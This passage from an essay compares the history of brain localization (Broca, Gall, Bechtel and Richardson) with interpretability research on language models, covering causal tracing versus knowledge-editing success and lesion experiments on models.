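If editing works best where the fact is stored, a larger tracing effect at a layer should predict a more successful edit there. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

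These percentages exaggerate the result a little. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the others, which left hardly any for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much more of the variation in these tests, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

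Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, but they distinguish this from where someone can best change the fact. An edit at one layer may override information that the model has gathered at others. They state their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Researchers have since found that the relation varies between models. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited at every layer and picked the one that worked best over a whole dataset. On a set of biographical facts, editing that layer gave an accuracy of 0.83 in one model and 0.85 in another, compared with 0.69 and 0.68 for layers chosen by causal tracing. The comparison favours their method because they picked the layer using the same questions they scored it on, though they report that layers picked on other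 data also do well.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that generate text by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, tracing and editing success rose and fell together across the layers, with a correlation of 0.98, but in Dream the correlation was only 0.33. Both figures compare averages for groups of layers, as Meng and colleagues did. Even the higher correlation does not show that tracing a particular fact would identify where to edit it.

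*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), however, reports that edits to models that take in speech worked better at the layers and word positions where tracing found larger effects, although it compares only a few combinations. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the method of choosing layers made little difference. Editing the last three layers scored 94.8 for reliability, editing layers picked by tracing scored 95.2, and editing layers picked separately for each input scored 96.0. Picking layers separately for each input did worst on generality, at 91.1 against about 93 for the other two methods.

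Tracing can also locate the same fact in different layers depending on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with a prompt beginning "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. Three prompts about one fact show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Researchers still use the method. *Moir* (2026) selects layers for editing by causal tracing, but warns that the weights there "do not store facts in isolation".

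Someone who has never heard of Broca or Gall can learn from all this that a good localization may be a poor guide to where to intervene. They can also learn how poor a guide it was, in which models, and for what kind of fact, which they couldn't learn from any history of brain science.

### Five uses of a template

History might still add something by providing templates, which are past episodes used as guides to what will happen, or should be done, in a new field. A template can be used in at least five ways, and each requires different things to be true of the past episode.

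| Use | Example | What has to be true of the past |
|---|---|---|
| A vocabulary for classifying results | "This is a complex localization" | Nothing |
| Proof that a kind of error can happen | "Damaging a system can hide what a part does" | At least one real case of the error |
| A forecast | "Simple localizations will give way to complex ones" | The change happened often, and in that order |
| An estimate of how often localizations fail | "Most of them fail" | The episodes are representative and include successes and failures |
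| A diagnosis with a remedy | "They fail because functions are spread out, so intervene in several places" | The failures happened for the reason given |

#### Vocabulary

The terms simple, complex and integrated would be just as useful if Bechtel and Richardson had made up their episodes. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in causal tracing of GPT-J, the strongest effects for a rule's formula and its description were in layers 2 to 4, while those for particular instances of the rule were in layers 13 to 15. This is roughly a complex localization, since the researchers divided the knowledge of a rule into several forms and assigned them to different layers. They then edited the two groups of layers separately.

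The result of Meng and colleagues is harder to classify. If the capacity is recalling a fact, the result is close to a simple localization, but if the capacity is answering a question, recall is only one step. Broca's 1861 claim has the same ambiguity, since articulate speech was only one part of language in his scheme. Both cases show why it helps to name the capacity before classifying the result, but one could learn this without studying Broca.

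Readers of *Discovering Complexity* know that simple localizations seldom survive, so they may doubt a result just because it is called a simple localization. But the label only describes the kind of result it is, and predicting that the result will fail requires evidence.

#### Proof that an error can happen

One true case is enough to prove that an error is possible, and several cases have survived historians' scrutiny. Harden and Young dismissed a real intermediate of fermentation because their extract had lost the enzymes that process it. Gall collected skulls in a way that could never have proved him wrong. Closer study has made these cases more useful, because historians have described exactly how each mistake came about.

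The case does have to be real, however. Broca did not place all of language in one spot, so warning interpretability researchers against repeating that mistake of his gets the history wrong. A better warning from the same episode is that Broca had to infer where the damage began from a brain that had lost tissue in several regions.

Experiments on networks often provide better proof of a lesson than history does. Hase and colleagues, for example, showed directly that finding a fact in a model and changing it are different problems. Machine learning researchers also know of an error similar to Harden and Young's. Adding noise to part of a model or setting its weights to zero may put the model in a state that never occurred in training, and its behaviour is then weak evidence of how that part normally works. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) give this warning about their own experiments in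 *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, citing earlier work on machine learning rather than biochemistry.

Lessons can also go from neural networks to brains. *Trading places*, an essay for neuroscientists in The Transmitter, cites "localization illusions" in neural networks as a reason for caution about experiments on brains. In these illusions, an intervention leads researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of the network. Historical cases are most useful for errors that nobody has yet looked for in a network.

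#### Forecast

Forecasting that simple localizations will give way to complex ones requires knowing that this usually happened, and that it happened because the simple ones failed. The corrected record is mixed. Fermentation fits the pattern, but the citric acid cycle and Wernicke's second region do not. Researchers did eventually divide up the functions once credited to Broca's area, but this took more than a century, so it is little help in planning next year's research.

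The networks themselves provide better evidence for the forecast. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) summarizes much earlier research by stating that a network's mechanisms do not in general map neatly onto individual units, attention heads (subdivisions of a layer's attention part) or layers. Interpretability research also seems to have gone through a change like the one Bechtel and Richardson describe. Williams and colleagues recount that early work on image classifiers suggested that single units encode attributes such as "red" or "vertical edge", whereas many researchers now look for features spread across many units.

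A researcher who assigns "legal language" to a pattern across hundreds of units, instead of to one unit, has changed her idea of what a part is, but she still assigns one whole function to one part. A complex localization would divide the recognition of legal language into smaller functions, as Olah and his colleagues did for curves. The change from units to features is therefore not quite a move from simple to complex localization, though someone who expects that familiar sequence could easily count it as one.

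It is still an open question what the parts of a neural network are. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) starts from the premise that the best way to decompose a network is not obvious, and proposes dividing up the parameters themselves instead of the activity they produce. Forecasts about where functions will be found are hard to check while researchers disagree about what could contain them.

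#### Estimate

Philosophers' episodes are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often localizations fail, however accurately historians retell them.

A critic can also compile a list of failures from interpretability itself. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* reviews methods from the past 15 years, beginning with pictures of what makes a unit respond, and concludes that none has stood the test of time. These examples at least concern neural networks. But the essay argues against the field, so its list has the same weakness as a list of successes chosen by an enthusiast.

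Researchers who experiment on networks decide in advance what to count, so they can report rates with a known denominator. The history of localization has never had such a rate. Datta and colleagues compared their best single layer with the best layer for each fact, using three models and five datasets. In five of the fifteen comparisons they found no statistically significant difference, and in most of the others the difference was small.

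#### Diagnosis and remedy

A diagnosis depends most on accurate history because it has to get the reasons right as well as the events. If Gall's only fault was poor evidence, the remedy is better measurement and larger samples. But if Young is right that Gall also mistook names for causes, more careful measurement would not have helped.

The two diagnoses lead to different advice about features. Suppose researchers find a feature that is active when a model reads legal documents, and they use it to explain the model's legal style. The first diagnosis implies that they should check that the feature responds reliably to legal text. The Anthropic team that Rabiza describes did something like this when it used one language model to write a description of each feature and another to predict from that description when the feature would be active. Young's diagnosis implies that researchers should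 also find out what the feature contributes to the output, because a description can be accurate about when a feature is active without explaining what the model does with it. It therefore matters here which historian is right about Gall, although a researcher could defend both checks without mentioning him.

The usual story about the brain, in which a function assigned to one place turns out to depend on several, can also suggest a diagnosis that fails when tested. Someone who knows the story might think tracing does not predict where editing works because facts are spread over several layers, and editing one layer at a time misses most of them. The remedy would be to edit several layers together. Hase and colleagues tried this with two methods that edit five neighbouring layers, the same number that they restored when tracing, and tracing predicted success no better. They got nearly identical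 results when they kept only facts whose tracing effects fell within a few layers. Facts may still be spread out, but that does not seem to be why tracing and editing disagree.

### Can experiments correct a bad story?

One might say that none of this matters much, because history only suggests hypotheses and experiments decide between them. An invented example shows how quickly evidence can outweigh a bad starting point. Suppose a researcher reads some tidied histories, comes away believing that eight in ten localizations fail, and gives this belief the weight of ten observations. She then tests 100 localizations in networks and finds that 30 fail. Her combined estimate is

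$$\frac{8+30}{10+100} \approx 35\%.$$

If better histories had led her to expect three failures in ten, her estimate would be 30%. The failure rates she would expect from the two sets of histories differ by 50 percentage points, but after 100 tests her two estimates would differ by about five points.

Roll and colleagues, for example, started from the tradition of Broca and Wernicke and tested whether damage to a language model produces anything like human aphasia. In five models of about a billion parameters each, they set a random fraction of the weights in one component to zero, at five levels from none to all. They collected 112,426 responses from the damaged models. Another language model scored each response for 21 symptoms, such as repetition, vagueness and broken grammar, and the researchers compared the results with 6,000 samples of human language, most of them from people with aphasia.

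Damaging the attention parts produced a different mixture of symptoms from damaging the feed-forward parts. Damage to early layers mostly affected grammar and meaning, while damage to later ones affected fluency and the form of words. But the mixtures were largely unlike those of human patients. From this comparison, which does not depend on an accurate account of 1861, Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia has a lot to do with how the human brain in particular learns and processes language.

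A distorted story can, however, influence what researchers decide to test. Roll and colleagues were responding partly to studies that had compared damaged models with the standard types of aphasia and reported that the models reproduced some of them. Roll and colleagues also found that some damaged models resembled some types more than others, but when they scored the symptoms separately, they found large differences that the comparison by type had missed. The earlier studies were also experiments, and their tests did not correct the categories they had started with.

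The categories in this case came from clinical practice, not from a mistaken history, so the example supports the worry only indirectly. The story that Broca discovered the centre of language is a more direct example, because it encourages researchers to look for a "Broca's area" in a text model. Researchers who read Broca's own account would have reason to hesitate, because he localized the coordination of speech movements, and a model that only produces text makes no such movements. They might still have good reasons, unrelated to Broca's first patients, to look for a part that handles grammar.

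According to elsiejang1 in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, the researcher Sharkey similarly argues that interpretability as a whole took its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience without examining whether they suit artificial networks. If so, researchers could run many careful experiments on features without ever asking whether features are the right parts to study.

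I think the disagreement depends mostly on how many hypotheses researchers can test. Kästner and Crook point out that anyone with access to a network can carry out any experiment they can think of, with perfect precision. Researchers looking for the best layer to edit in a 28-layer model can try every layer, so a misleading history does almost no harm. But The Transmitter reports that fully understanding a network's circuits can require, in the worst case, a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of units. A group of 50 units has $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) subsets that researchers could silence. They then have to rely on heuristics, as in chess, and if they take one from an inaccurate history, they may never test the alternative that would have shown the heuristic to be wrong.

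Accurate history can sometimes provide a better list of alternatives. Broca considered three possibilities for speech (one convolution, one lobe or no fixed place), and these also apply to the recall of facts if "convolution" is replaced with "layer" and "lobe" with "range of layers". Hase and colleagues plotted where tracing located 652 facts and found many outside layers 4 to 9, the range usually edited, with some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. This rules out a single layer and counts against a single narrow range. The popular story, in which Broca proves that speech has one location, leaves out the other two possibilities.
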